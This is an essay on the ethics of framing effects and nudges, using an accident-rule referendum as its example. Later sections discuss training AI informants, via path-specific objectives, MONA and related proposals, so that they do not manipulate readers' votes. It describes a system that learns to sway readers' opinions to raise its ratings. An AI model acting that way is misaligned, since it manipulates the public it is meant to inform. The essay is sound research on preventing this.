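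We are always subject to some unintentional nonrational influences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't by itself make it legitimate to use such influences intentionally. It gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't defend this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. The encyclopedia credits similar arguments to Thomas Douglas and to Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025).

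This is convincing about Jones, but his shove differs from ordinary bumping in its effect as well as its aim, because only the shove puts someone on the platform, whereas the campaigner's words have the same effect as the clerk's. For a closer parallel, suppose the crowd surges and Jones has to step left or right, pushing out either his rival on the left or a stranger on the right. If he steps left to make his rival late, the rival can still complain, even though someone had to be pushed out. The rival would just have been unlucky if Jones had stepped left out of habit. So the critics seem to be right that an aim can be objectionable even when some such effect was unavoidable.

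But suppose the stranger is rushing to a hospital, and Jones steps left to spare the stranger the delay. He has again chosen whom to push out by looking at the effects, but this time his choice was decent. His earlier choice was wrong because of the particular effect he wanted. Choosing for an effect isn't always wrong, and when the effects are unavoidable it may be wrong to ignore them.

Douglas's *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022) examines a close relative of the inevitability argument. According to this defence, a nudge wrongs nobody if it only replaces influences that would have been there anyway with others of the same kind. Douglas imagines cafeteria staff spraying the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for vegetable flavours. The spray is visible, but the staff don't draw attention to it. Many people would find this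 worse than putting the salad at eye level. Yet chemicals in our brains and surroundings affect our appetites all the time, so the spray also just replaces some chemical influences with others. The new influence is deliberate and pushes in a new direction, but the same is true of most nudges.

Douglas argues that if the defence excuses ordinary nudges, it also excuses the spray. This should trouble campaigners, because if "something was going to influence the voters anyway" justified the "prevents 900" framing, it would seem to justify pumping a drug into polling stations to make people feel warmly about safety rules.

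### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, accept much of this criticism. Paternalism isn't inevitable, since Carolyn could just maximize profits. Nudging isn't inevitable either, since she could make the desserts hard to reach, which wouldn't count as a nudge because a nudge has to be easy to resist. Influence is inevitable, but no one denied that. They think a different version of the argument survives, which applies only to someone who can predict the effects of all the available options. This version is the closest to the informant's situation.

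Ivanković and Moles change the example so that Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict what customers will eat under every available arrangement, including the existing one. A customer who has read about these techniques accuses her of manipulating him. She admits that she chose the arrangement with its effects in mind, but replies that she had to choose one and knew how each would steer people. Ivanković and Moles think this reply answers his accusation.

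Suppose Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and can predict the effects of only one cafeteria arrangement. If he then manages a cafeteria and tries out what he has learned, the customer has a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have chosen an arrangement whose effects he couldn't predict.

Carolyn and Bill both have control over the setting, since both can move the food. *Control over the effects* also requires knowing what moving the food will do. Bill has this kind of control only if he uses his one trick, so he can easily avoid it, but Carolyn has it whatever she does. Ivanković and Moles think control over effects is what worries people about nudging, and that nobody can fault Carolyn for having it when she couldn't avoid it.

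The protests get Carolyn sacked anyway. The remaining staff, who know nothing about nudging, happen to put the food in nearly the same places. The cafeteria then hires James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, sees what effect the arrangement will have, and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has no better complaint against Carolyn than against James, and that it therefore makes no significant moral difference whether a manager with this knowledge creates an arrangement or leaves one in place.

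This seems right, and it matters for the accident rule. An informant that knows silence will defeat the rule can't treat silence as staying out of the vote, and it can't excuse itself by leaving someone else's wording in place. Suppose a novice has left a draft that says "prevents 900", and a colleague with the full table of forecasts lets it go out. The colleague has as much control over the vote as the campaigner.

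### How much must Carolyn know?

Carolyn needs to predict less than one might expect. She needs a "fairly good idea" of what each arrangement of the food will do. This requires at least a good record of predicting which food an arrangement will promote most and which it will hold back most. She can make occasional mistakes and needn't put her predictions in figures, but she must know her customers. If most of them eat meat, she might put a vegan dish in the second most prominent place, because they would notice and resist being steered if it were in the most prominent one. She only has to predict what customers will do as a group, and may have no idea what the man complaining to her will have for lunch.

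An informant might meet this standard using today's language models, which can often predict which of two wordings will win more support. But if the informant knows only which wording will do better, it controls which way support moves, not whether the rule passes.

The number of options also matters. Ivanković and Moles describe a prison warden who has only two colours of paint and good evidence that green walls calm prisoners and red ones make them more aggressive. The warden is no expert but can't avoid choosing a colour with a known effect. Framing is often like this. If an informant has only two wordings and knows that one wins more support, it also knows that the other wins less. The informant can be in Carolyn's position or the novice's, but it is hard to see how it could be in Bill's.

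### An excuse for knowing more

With five options, an informant can be like Bill. Suppose it has a forecast only for "prevents 900", knows that this is an unusually persuasive way to report a rule, and uses it to win votes. The public can complain. The informant then buys forecasts for the other four options, finds that "prevents 900" is still the best for its purposes, and publishes the same sentence for the same reason. It is now in Carolyn's position, so according to the argument the public can no longer complain. Yet its readers are no better off, and the informant is more powerful, because it can choose the most effective of five options instead of using the only one it understands. If this were a complete excuse, any campaigner who could pay for enough research would have it.

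The excuse does have some force, though. A football referee who is a cousin of one of the players should usually let someone else take the match. In a village where everyone is everyone's cousin, it makes no sense to object that the referee is related to the players, because any referee would be. But the other team can still object if the referee awards a penalty *because* a favourite cousin will take it. Similarly, Carolyn can say that she couldn't help knowing what her arrangement would do. That is a good answer to a customer who objects to her having control over the effects, but not to one who objects that she used the control to get him to eat salad.

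Partial knowledge also complicates the contrast with Bill. In a footnote, Ivanković and Moles describe Bridget, who can predict the effects of several arrangements but not all of them. They say she falls short of the threshold for inevitability, so she doesn't get Carolyn's excuse. But they add that the more options she can predict, the weaker the case for requiring her to avoid control, because she would have to give up more of the good she could do.

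Suppose the informant can forecast the effect of every option except silence. It could avoid controlling the effect by saying nothing, but then it wouldn't be doing its job. The public would have hardly any more reason to complain about this informant than about one that could forecast the effect of silence too. The complaint seems to depend on whether the informant had a reasonable alternative that didn't involve using its knowledge, and counting forecasts is only a rough way to find that out.

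### How much of the effect was inevitable?

The law professor Gregory Mitchell objected that people needn't remain subject to framing effects, since asking them to give reasons for their choices can reduce those effects. Ivanković and Moles reply with the story of Jeff, a high school senior whose cafeteria puts up posters warning students about how displays affect them. He reads the posters for a few days, then gets busy with exams and his social life and stops noticing them. People can't reflect on every choice, so many will still be open to influence.

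The reply is more convincing for lunches than for referendums. Jeff eats in the cafeteria every day, but the public will vote on the accident rule only once, so voters wouldn't have time to get used to a request to write down their reasons first and stop noticing it. The request might not remove the framing effect, but it might make the effect too small to decide the vote.

An informant can also reduce the effect by reporting both figures, which leaves only the three points that depend on their order. So even if some framing effect was inevitable, a 15-point effect wasn't. An informant that could easily have reduced the effect needs an excuse other than inevitability.

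### Does parity excuse or condemn?

Ivanković and Moles also claim that when an architect can reliably predict an effect, intending it is morally equivalent to merely foreseeing it. This doesn't follow from the story of James, which compares arranging the food with leaving it alone, because a person can do either with or without intending the effect. James is happy with the arrangement he finds, but we don't know whether he would have changed it if it had led people to buy more cake. The colleague who lets the novice's draft go out is like the clerk if they would have let "leaves 100" go out just as readily, and like the campaigner if they would have rewritten it.

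In support of this second kind of parity, Ivanković and Moles cite Knobe's experiments, though they acknowledge that participants usually didn't treat foreseen benefits as intended. They also quote the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote in 2021 that once behavioural science shows us how settings affect choices, "intentionality is forced, in a sense", because we can no longer say we didn't know and we still have to set things up somehow.

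They suggest two readings of this remark. It may mean that knowledge brings foreseeing morally closer to intending, but then it restates their claim without adding an argument for it. Or it may mean that intending and foreseeing become hard to tell apart. That is often true, but a distinction can matter even if it is hard to apply, and swapping the forecasts is one way of applying it. An informant with this knowledge clearly has to choose a wording whose effect it knows, but it doesn't have to choose the wording for that effect, just as a tenant can take the cheaper flat despite the bar downstairs.

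Ivanković and Moles say that reliable prediction "downplays" the significance of intention, but they leave open by how much. They think the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it doesn't change what is permissible in their cases, and that anyone who disagrees has the burden of showing that it does. They allow that intentions might matter when someone harms people as a means to a good result, but say that none of their examples is like that. The campaigner's case might be, if swaying people through a quirk in how they think harms them, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

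Even if we accept parity, it only commits us to treating the campaigner and the clerk alike. We can conclude that neither has done anything wrong if we are sure the clerk hasn't, or that both have wronged the voters if we are sure the campaigner has.

Ivanković and Moles can resist the harsher conclusion. Every option open to the informant had an effect that it foresaw. If choosing an option with a foreseen effect were wrong in itself, the informant would do wrong whatever it did, just because it foresaw the effects. That is hard to believe, so such choices can't be wrong in themselves. Given parity, choosing an option *for* its effect can't be wrong in itself either.

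This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that foreseen and intended effects are morally equivalent. Anyone who thinks that aims matter can reply that the informant could have avoided wrongdoing by choosing its wording for some other reason. The fact that foreseen effects are unavoidable therefore can't settle whether it is objectionable to intend them.

It would also be surprising if a good forecast made the method of influence irrelevant. Suppose Carolyn could predict what her customers would eat with and without Douglas's spray. She would then have to choose between two options with known effects, so by this argument, her intent to influence them shouldn't count against using the spray. Ivanković and Moles could reply that there are other reasons not to drug people. But then someone could also look for other reasons not to use a framing effect on voters, such as that it works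 only if they don't notice it.

### Whose business is the vote?

Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, concedes that designers can often avoid intended nudging, for instance by designing a park with only beauty and cost in mind. He thinks critics would not object to such a park even if the designer foresaw how it would affect people. But he denies that the park is morally better for having been designed that way. If someone can change a setting without giving anything up, leaving it as it is needs as much justification as changing it. And there is often nothing wrong with trying to influence people, such as by choosing one warning sign over another because it will make them more careful. It may be wrong, however, to influence people for the sake of something that isn't one's legitimate concern.

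These positions give different verdicts on the accident rule, assuming that the informant has all five forecasts.

| Position | A campaigner writes "prevents 900" to win votes | A clerk writes it out of habit | An opponent stays silent so that the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein | Fine if it makes people better off | Fine if it makes people better off | Fine if it makes people better off |
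| Hausman and Welch | Imposes the campaigner's will | Doesn't impose the clerk's will | Imposes the opponent's will |
| Grill | Depends on whether the result is the campaigner's legitimate concern | Needs a justification too, despite the lack of any aim | Needs as much justification as speaking |
| Ivanković and Moles | Depends on the direction of the influence | Same verdict as for the campaigner | Depends on the direction of the influence |

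Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off "as judged by themselves" is difficult to apply here. The wording changes the public's judgement of the rule, so the informant can't use that judgement to choose the wording. It could instead decide for itself whether the rule is good and write accordingly, but then there seems to be little reason to hold a vote.

Ivanković and Moles face a similar problem. They want to shift the argument from whether influence is permissible to which direction it should take. This is sensible in a cafeteria, because most people agree that vegetables are good for children, and children's health is part of a school's business. But in a referendum, the public is supposed to decide the direction.

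Grill's view handles this better. An office whose job is to inform voters can choose a wording because people will understand it, and nobody should object to its choosing a framing for that effect. But the result of the vote isn't the office's concern, so it shouldn't choose a wording to get the rule passed. A road safety charity can choose one for that purpose, at least if it is open about its aim. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, similarly argues that because choice architects can't avoid contributing to what people do, they may consider which choices they are contributing to. She holds that this is often within their own "legitimate sphere of control", which leaves room for a referendum to be an exception.

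Public opinion also seems to depend on what a nudge is for and how it works. *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2015) discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues. About 83% of the Swedes and 76% of the Americans accepted a company rearranging its cafeteria to make employees healthier. But fewer than half of the Americans accepted making people organ donors unless they opted out, or adding a climate fee to air fares unless travellers declined it. Sunstein suspects people dislike having their inattention used against them when a choice is costly or morally sensitive. A vote is at least morally sensitive, so people might well object to the campaigner's wording while accepting the salad at eye level.

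Sunstein still insists that choice architecture "cannot be wished away", but he thinks choice architects can aspire to some kinds of neutrality, including neutrality "across political views". The informant can't be neutral in its effects, because every option on its list gives one side the result it wants. If it can be neutral, its neutrality must lie in how it chooses, for instance by using a wording it would have used whichever side gained.

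This makes the informant's reasons matter in a way they don't under parity. Ivanković and Moles allow that an architect may have to give reasons that the public could accept. The clerk can easily do so by citing the office's usual practice. But a campaigner in the same office could cite it too, so the requirement does little to protect the public unless it also matters whether the reason given is the real one.

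## Can a speaker choose a framing without regard to an effect it predicts?

Every wording affects the vote on the accident rule, so an informant that wants to avoid influencing the vote can't do so by finding a neutral wording. It could still try to choose its wording without regard to the effect, by tossing a coin, giving both figures, letting its readers choose, following a fixed rule, or refusing to look at the forecast.

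### Tossing a coin

Suppose the informant tosses a coin to choose between "prevents 900" and "leaves 100". The rule passes on heads and fails on tails, and the informant has picked neither result. The philosopher Wilkinson, whom Ivanković and Moles quote, says that nobody is "under anyone else's control" when chance decides the arrangement.

But there are several ways to use chance, and the informant can forecast the results of all of them.

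| How the informant uses chance | Predicted support | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for everybody, between the two phrases | 62% or 47% | 1 in 2 |
| One draw for everybody, from all four reports | 62%, 56%, 53% or 47% | 3 in 4 |
| A separate toss for each reader, between the two phrases | About 54.5% | Practically certain |

An informant that lets a coin decide the wording still has to choose how to toss it, and that choice can affect the result. If each reader gets a separate toss, about half the public hears each phrase, and support is about halfway between 62% and 47%, which is enough for the rule to pass. An informant that wanted the rule to pass could recommend this method as the fairest. An opponent could recommend a single toss for everybody, which sounds just as fair but halves the rule's chances.

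Ivanković and Moles also point out that some results of a random choice may be harmful. Displaying iron-supplemented food prominently would benefit most cafeteria customers but could seriously harm those with hemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. A manager who leaves everything to chance has to accept this layout if it comes up. Vetoing it would mean using a prediction about behaviour, and the manager might then as well veto the layouts that benefit nobody.

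With the accident rule, a veto can easily decide the outcome. If the informant vetoes "leaves 100" because it would defeat a good rule, the rule passes with every remaining report, and the coin no longer matters. But the informant could also veto a wording because people would misunderstand it. If similar rules usually prevent 700 accidents, "leaves 100" wrongly suggests that this one is unusually weak, and the informant can reject it for that reason without knowing anything about the vote. This veto also depends on an effect of the wording, but that effect is on what readers understand, which is the informant's job. The need for a veto therefore shows that an informant shouldn't ignore every effect of its words, though it can still ignore their effect on the vote.

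Ivanković and Moles also find it hard to imagine a doctor randomizing the framing once a patient has asked for help. But the doctor could toss a coin. It would be harder to explain to the patient why the doctor did this instead of giving both figures.

### Giving both figures

A speaker who gives both figures has only their order left to choose. The accident rule passes in either order, with 56% in one and 53% in the other. But if support were five points lower, the order would decide the vote, because the rule would pass with 51% in one order and fail with 48% in the other.

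Still, the choice of order would decide the vote less often than the choice of phrase. The choice of phrase decides it if the midpoint between the two phrases' forecasts is within 7.5 points of 50%, whereas the choice of order decides it only if the midpoint is within 1.5 points. If the rules' popularity is spread evenly over this range, order decides the vote a fifth as often. The informant could also print half its notices in each order, much as some American states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballots.

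The philosopher Eric Chwang (2015), writing about consent to medical treatment, rejects both disclosing every framing and looking for a neutral one, and would rather debias patients so that the framing no longer affects them. Giving both figures removes most of the effect, though not all of it, and adds only one phrase, so its imperfection is a weak reason for an office to reject it.

### Warning readers, or letting them choose

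In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, Gelfand (2022) proposes debiasing people by warning them about what influences their decisions. He imagines a surgeon who believes that patients are more likely to agree to surgery if she wears scrubs. Wearing anything else would make them less likely to agree, so she can't avoid influencing them. But she can tell them about this influence, and also that thinking about success rates makes people more willing to consent than thinking about failure rates. Gelfand calls such a warning a *meta-nudge*. It is meant to return patients to the decision they would have made without the original nudge. In *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016), he had already argued that doctors can avoid many nudges that others call unavoidable.

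He knows of no study that tests whether warnings work on nudges. The nearest evidence he cites is on priming, in which exposure to one thing affects how people respond to the next. Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues used priming to change people's attitudes to risk, and found that drawing attention to the influence could cancel it or even make people overcorrect. But warnings seem to do little to weaken defaults, the options that apply unless people choose something else. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues discuss the worry that defaults "typically work best in the dark". They told people filling in a hypothetical advance directive, which gives instructions for future medical care, that the form contained a default, but the default still influenced their choices.

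A warning about "prevents 900" might therefore correct too little or too much for the phrase's effect. An informant that predicts well enough will know which in advance, so the phrase with a warning becomes one more option in its table.

It is also unclear what the warning should restore. In Gelfand's example, a nudge leads a risk-averse patient to accept surgery. She had an attitude to risk before the nudge, so a warning could try to restore it. But most of the public have no opinion about the accident rule before they hear the figures. The warning also shouldn't aim for the 49% support found among people who are told nothing, because they lack the facts.

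Gelfand also suggests that doctors ask patients whether they want to be nudged. A public office could similarly let each reader choose whether to see the number of accidents prevented or the number remaining. If readers who choose differently are otherwise alike, the rule will pass as long as more than a fifth of readers ask for the accidents prevented. The informant can predict this too, and it can influence readers' choices through the order in which it lists the options. But someone who asked for a figure has less reason to complain than someone who had no say, and readers who want both figures can ask for both.

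### Following a rule

The clerk's wording follows the office's house style. A critic can reply that somebody chose that style and could have foreseen that it would make safety rules more popular. If choosing a sentence means choosing its effect on one vote, choosing a style means choosing its average effect on all the votes. The office could cite a further rule for choosing styles, but somebody chose that rule too.

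When the office chooses a style rather than a single sentence, it foresees an average effect instead of a particular one. But if foreseeing a sentence's effect isn't the same as intending it, neither is foreseeing a style's average effect. The office may have picked the style because readers find it easy to follow. One way to find out, as with a single sentence, is to ask whether it would have picked the same style if the average effect had been the opposite.

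The office can also pick a style whose effects vary from case to case, such as always giving both figures with the larger one first. This helps the accident rule, where 900 comes first, but hurts a rule that prevents only 200 accidents in 1,000, where the 800 that would still happen come first. If the office expects about as many rules of each kind, and the order matters about as much for each, the effects roughly cancel out, so even the foreseen average effect gives nobody a reason to choose the style.

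This style isn't neutral in every way, because it helps effective rules and hurts weak ones. Someone who knew which rules were coming up could adopt the style to help or hurt them, so it is best to settle it before anyone knows. The office must also stick to it, because if the clerk checks the forecast each time and follows the style only when the predicted effect is acceptable, the clerk is choosing by that effect.

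A fixed style will sometimes mislead people, as "prevents 900" does if similar rules usually prevent 990 accidents. The office therefore needs some exceptions, and a clerk could use them to favour one side. The office can limit this risk by allowing exceptions only to prevent misunderstanding, and by having the clerk add the missing comparison instead of changing the phrase.

### Refusing to look

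The simplest way to keep a forecast from influencing a choice is to avoid making the forecast. Ivanković and Moles consider whether institutions could do this by keeping experts on behaviour out of jobs like Carolyn's at the cafeteria. They expect this to get harder as more people learn about behavioural science. They also cite Grill's point that an institution could tell its designers to ignore behavioural effects but would struggle to check whether they did. If some expertise is unavoidable, they would rather have a competent Carolyn than someone who knows only one technique.

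Not looking may also be wilful ignorance, and courts generally don't let people escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind to a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. An informant that strongly suspects "prevents 900" will win more votes, and chooses not to look at the table of forecasts, fits this description.

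However, wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not for a purpose. The informant who refuses to look at the forecast is therefore at worst in the same position as the clerk, who looked and didn't care. Refusing to look was unnecessary if the clerk did nothing wrong, and it doesn't excuse the informant if the clerk did.

A speaker can have good reasons not to look at a forecast, apart from wanting an excuse. Many examiners mark papers without seeing the names on them, because a name could affect the mark even if they tried to ignore it. Nobody accuses them of wilful ignorance, since the name shouldn't affect the mark. Similarly, a forecast of the vote shouldn't affect how an informant words a report. But an informant that refused to look at a forecast of how many readers will misunderstand the report would be doing its job badly, like an examiner who refused to read the answers.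 An office could have one team test wordings for both effects and pass on only the results about understanding to the people who write the reports.

It is harder to keep predictions of readers' reactions from the writer when the writer is an AI system, because the model that writes the report may be able to make those predictions itself. The alternative is to let the model predict how readers will react but train it so that the prediction gives it no reason to prefer one wording over another.

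### Training a system not to use an effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to do this. Suppose developers train an informant by rewarding it according to the ratings that readers give its reports. Readers rate a report more highly if they understand it, but also if it has won them over to the rule. The causal diagram then has these arrows:

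- wording → understanding → rating
- wording → support for the rule → rating
- understanding → support for the rule

An ordinary system will learn to raise its rating by any method that works, including winning people over. Farquhar and colleagues call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to specify how we want it to be and deliberate action could easily make it worse. They give people's political beliefs as an example, and support for the rule is similar. A *path-specific objective* rewards the system only for effects that don't go through the delicate part. In training, developers calculate the rating each wording would get if support stayed at the level a default report would have produced.

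Let *u*(*a*) and *s*(*a*) be the understanding and support that result from wording *a*, let *R* be the rating, and let *d* be the default report. An ordinary system chooses *a* to maximize *R*(*u*(*a*), *s*(*a*)). A system with a path-specific objective chooses *a* to maximize *R*(*u*(*a*), *s*(*d*)).

For example, suppose the rating is a score for clarity plus a tenth of the percentage who support the rule. "Prevents 900" scores 5 for clarity, and giving both figures with the bad one first scores 5.5. The ordinary system predicts 62% support for the first wording and 53% for the second, so it compares 5 + 6.2 = 11.2 with 5.5 + 5.3 = 10.8 and writes "prevents 900". The system with the path-specific objective uses the level of support under the default report for both wordings. If that level is 50%, it compares 5 + 5 = 10 with 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 and gives both figures.

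The objective removes the arrows from wording and understanding into support, but only in the calculation used in training. In the world, the report still affects support, and the rule passes with 53%. A system trained this way would in effect act like the clerk. Farquhar and colleagues say it can be understood as not intending to affect the delicate part, in roughly Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. They distinguish this from trying not to affect it.

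They illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives and is worth only 1 point. The ice cream is worth 10 points by the short path, but a person beside a river is blocking the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to push the person in, because training evaluates the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path and has no reason to pull them out.

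An informant built like this would have no reason to reduce a framing effect. In the numerical example, it gives both figures only because doing so is clearer. If "prevents 900" had scored 6 for clarity, it would have written that and produced the full 62%.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that effects nobody aims at are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but not when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. Long-held beliefs may be stable in this way, but support for the accident rule isn't, because the rule passes or fails depending on which of two phrases someone happens to use.

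The problem appears in their own simulation, where a system recommends articles to users who, by assumption, become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Effects that no one aims at can also be systematic. If the favourable phrase is usually the clearer one, an informant rewarded only for clarity will make rules more popular year after year.

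Developers also have to choose the default report and decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the latter a complicated ethical decision. The default makes no difference in the example because clarity and support add up, but it would matter if supporters of the rule gave more credit for clarity than opponents did. The developers would then be in the same position as the office choosing its house style, because they can foresee which way each default will tend to shift support. They also need to estimate what support would have been under the default, which experiments alone generally can't reveal once effects spread over several steps.

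Farquhar and a different group of colleagues later proposed a simpler method in *MONA* (2025). It rewards each step an AI system takes according to an overseer's judgement of that step, not according to what happens afterwards. An overseer would score the informant's report before anyone voted on the rule, so the result of the vote couldn't affect the reward. The method doesn't require a model of readers' beliefs. But if the overseers favour the rule and give higher scores to reports that they expect to help it, the system will learn to write such reports.

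### Must a good explainer care what people believe?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that an AI indifferent to its effect on people would be much use as an explainer. He considers an AI that gives people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting, and says this fits our intuitions about manipulation well. But he also wants AI to discover important and surprising things and explain them to us, which he thinks it can't do without caring whether we end up understanding. He wants it to be like a disagreeable nerd who notices where we are confused and keeps looking for better ways to set us straight. Such an AI is trying to change our beliefs, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it will change what we want too.

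A commenter on the post suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach a particular conclusion. If people fully understood an argument but dismissed it because of a bias, such an AI wouldn't try to get around the bias.

This works fairly well for the accident rule. Suppose the informant tests how many readers can say both how many accidents the rule would prevent and how many would remain. After reading either phrase alone, 70% can, and after reading both figures in either order, 90% can (these percentages are invented). An informant that cares whether readers understand the accident figures, but not how they vote, will give both, and it can decide this without knowing the vote forecast. It has no reason to prefer either order, so it can toss a coin.

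The distinction is harder to keep when the informant answers questions. Suppose some readers wrongly think the rule will be expensive and others wrongly think it will prevent every accident. An informant that corrects only the first mistake is improving people's understanding, but it is also campaigning. To avoid campaigning, it would have to correct mistakes according to how serious they were, whichever side they helped.

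"Full understanding" can also come to mean agreement. A supporter of the rule may say that nobody who opposes it has really understood what 900 accidents are like. As another commenter pointed out, a conspiracy theorist can sincerely want people to understand a false theory, and to the theorist this may feel no different from explaining the truth. This is a smaller problem for an informant reporting the experts' figures than for the AI Byrnes has in mind, which would tell us things nobody else had discovered.

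Byrnes also argues more generally that our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a picture of free will in which people's choices have no earlier causes. If Bob tricks someone into pressing a button, we trace the act to Bob's will, not theirs. But people's decisions, and even their deepest desires, depend on their circumstances and biology, which others can change. The better an AI can model someone, the less sense it can make of the difference between letting them decide and deciding for them. Similarly, someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether the rocks are expressing themselves. They can choose not to think about how their actions will affect the pile, but Byrnes says this is different from letting the rocks express themselves.

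He also fears that a desire not to manipulate people would do little to restrain an AI with other ambitions. People who get good at influencing others tend to call their influence counsel or inspiration, and an AI could do the same.

A commenter replied that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. On this account, one agent says something false or partial that predictably gives another agent false beliefs, and the second agent acts on them in a way that suits the first. This covers Bob's trick but does not obviously cover the campaigner's, because "prevents 900" is true and anyone who knows the total can work out the rest.

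An informant can separate the effects of facts from the effects of wording. Suppose that support would be only 52% if the informant truthfully reported that the rule "prevents 500". The ten-point difference from "prevents 900" would come from the change in the facts, while the 15-point difference between "prevents 900" and "leaves 100" comes from wording alone, because both describe the same facts. An informant that could model people perfectly could measure both differences exactly, so better prediction would make the distinction clearer.

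This distinction doesn't quite separate counsel from manipulation, because a speaker's choice of phrase can itself give listeners information. It also helps less in the case Byrnes worries about most, when someone is trying to change people's values, because there may be no facts for those people to respond to.

### Changing plans and changing values

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier suggested, only as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for changing people's values at all, compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information can change what people want. In the comments, Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes their plan to go there, but not their values. Harms's concern was with an AI changing how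 much someone cares about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering, which he said it shouldn't do.

Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection and added a note to the post. But he still couldn't use the proposal, because he didn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies.

Harms allows an AI to change people's plans but not their values, which might not rule out framing effects. When people who already want fewer accidents learn that the rule prevents 900, they change their plans, as Harms allows. When they hear "prevents 900" instead of "leaves 100", they may vote differently without caring any more or less about accidents than before. An AI could therefore choose the phrase that wins the vote without changing anybody's values.

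Some other suggestions in the comments deal with this better. One was that AI should influence beliefs only in permitted ways, usually without considering what people will do next. If it worries that people are about to make a mistake, it should explain why in a note rather than frame the discussion to get the result it wants. On this view, an informant that thinks the accident rule is a good idea may say so and give its reasons, but should write the report as if it had no opinion.

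Another commenter proposed asking whether people regard the way their opinions change as *legitimate*. We generally trust the opinions we will have after learning more, but not those we will have after getting drunk. Many people don't want to try heroin even though they expect they would then want more of it. The public could apply this test to the accident rule before hearing any figures. Most people would probably trust an opinion they formed after reading both figures in a random order. They would have much less reason to trust one they formed after reading whichever phrase the office expected would get the rule passed.

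## Is a speaker answerable for a framing effect it foresaw but did not intend?

A clerk who knows that the wording "prevents 900" will get the accident rule passed, but uses it only because the office always does, isn't trying to influence the vote. That fully excuses the clerk only if people are answerable solely for what they try to do. The man who woke his neighbours by mowing at six was answerable for waking them, though he wasn't trying to. Some philosophers think that even manipulation requires much less than a plan to mislead people.

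### An aim plus recklessness

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a person can manipulate someone without intending to mislead them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, it is enough to aim to influence what someone does and to show "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". She adds that manipulators needn't be aware of this aim.

This seems right about most campaigners. A campaigner who writes "prevents 900" wants votes and probably doesn't care whether readers decide through good reasoning or bad. Baron's definition still covers this campaigner because it doesn't require wanting readers to reason badly.

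Baron's definition does not cover the clerk. Under it, recklessness about the means counts as manipulation only when the person is pursuing an end. The clerk may be reckless about how the phrase works on readers, but isn't trying to get them to vote in any particular way.

Her earlier work suggests a different complaint. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, which people show by trying too hard to influence others, or by doing so in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is holding back when one ought to step in, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. The clerk knows that at least 15 people in 100 would vote differently after hearing the other phrase, and could remove most of the effect by adding a few words. A clerk who doesn't add them seems more like the host than a manipulator.

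### Aims that speakers don't know they have

The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, don't pay her enough attention. As Manne tells the story, Joan seems to be manipulatively trying to make her relatives feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne later goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. As the encyclopedia points out, anyone who thinks manipulation requires more conscious intention than this can deny that Joan is manipulative, but her relatives would probably not be persuaded.

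Joan does want something from her relatives, though, even if she wouldn't admit it to herself. In the workshop draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), Manne assumes that manipulative behaviour must be intentional but need not be fully deliberate or transparent to the person doing it. On her view, a clerk with no aim at all still isn't a manipulator, but it is harder to be sure that somebody has no aim. An informant might sincerely say that it doesn't care about the vote and still switch to "leaves 100" when an examiner swaps the forecasts. That informant would be like Joan, and its sincerity wouldn't clear it of manipulation.

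The draft also discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. She convinces a widow, for example, that the husband who had left her wanted to come back before he died. Manne thinks the people Amélie manipulated could fairly have complained if they had found out about her designs, although she meant well. Voters who went through the clerk's files would find a table of forecasts that the office had read and ignored, but no designs. They might well complain about the office's neglect, rather than about manipulation.

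### Not caring whether people see the reasons

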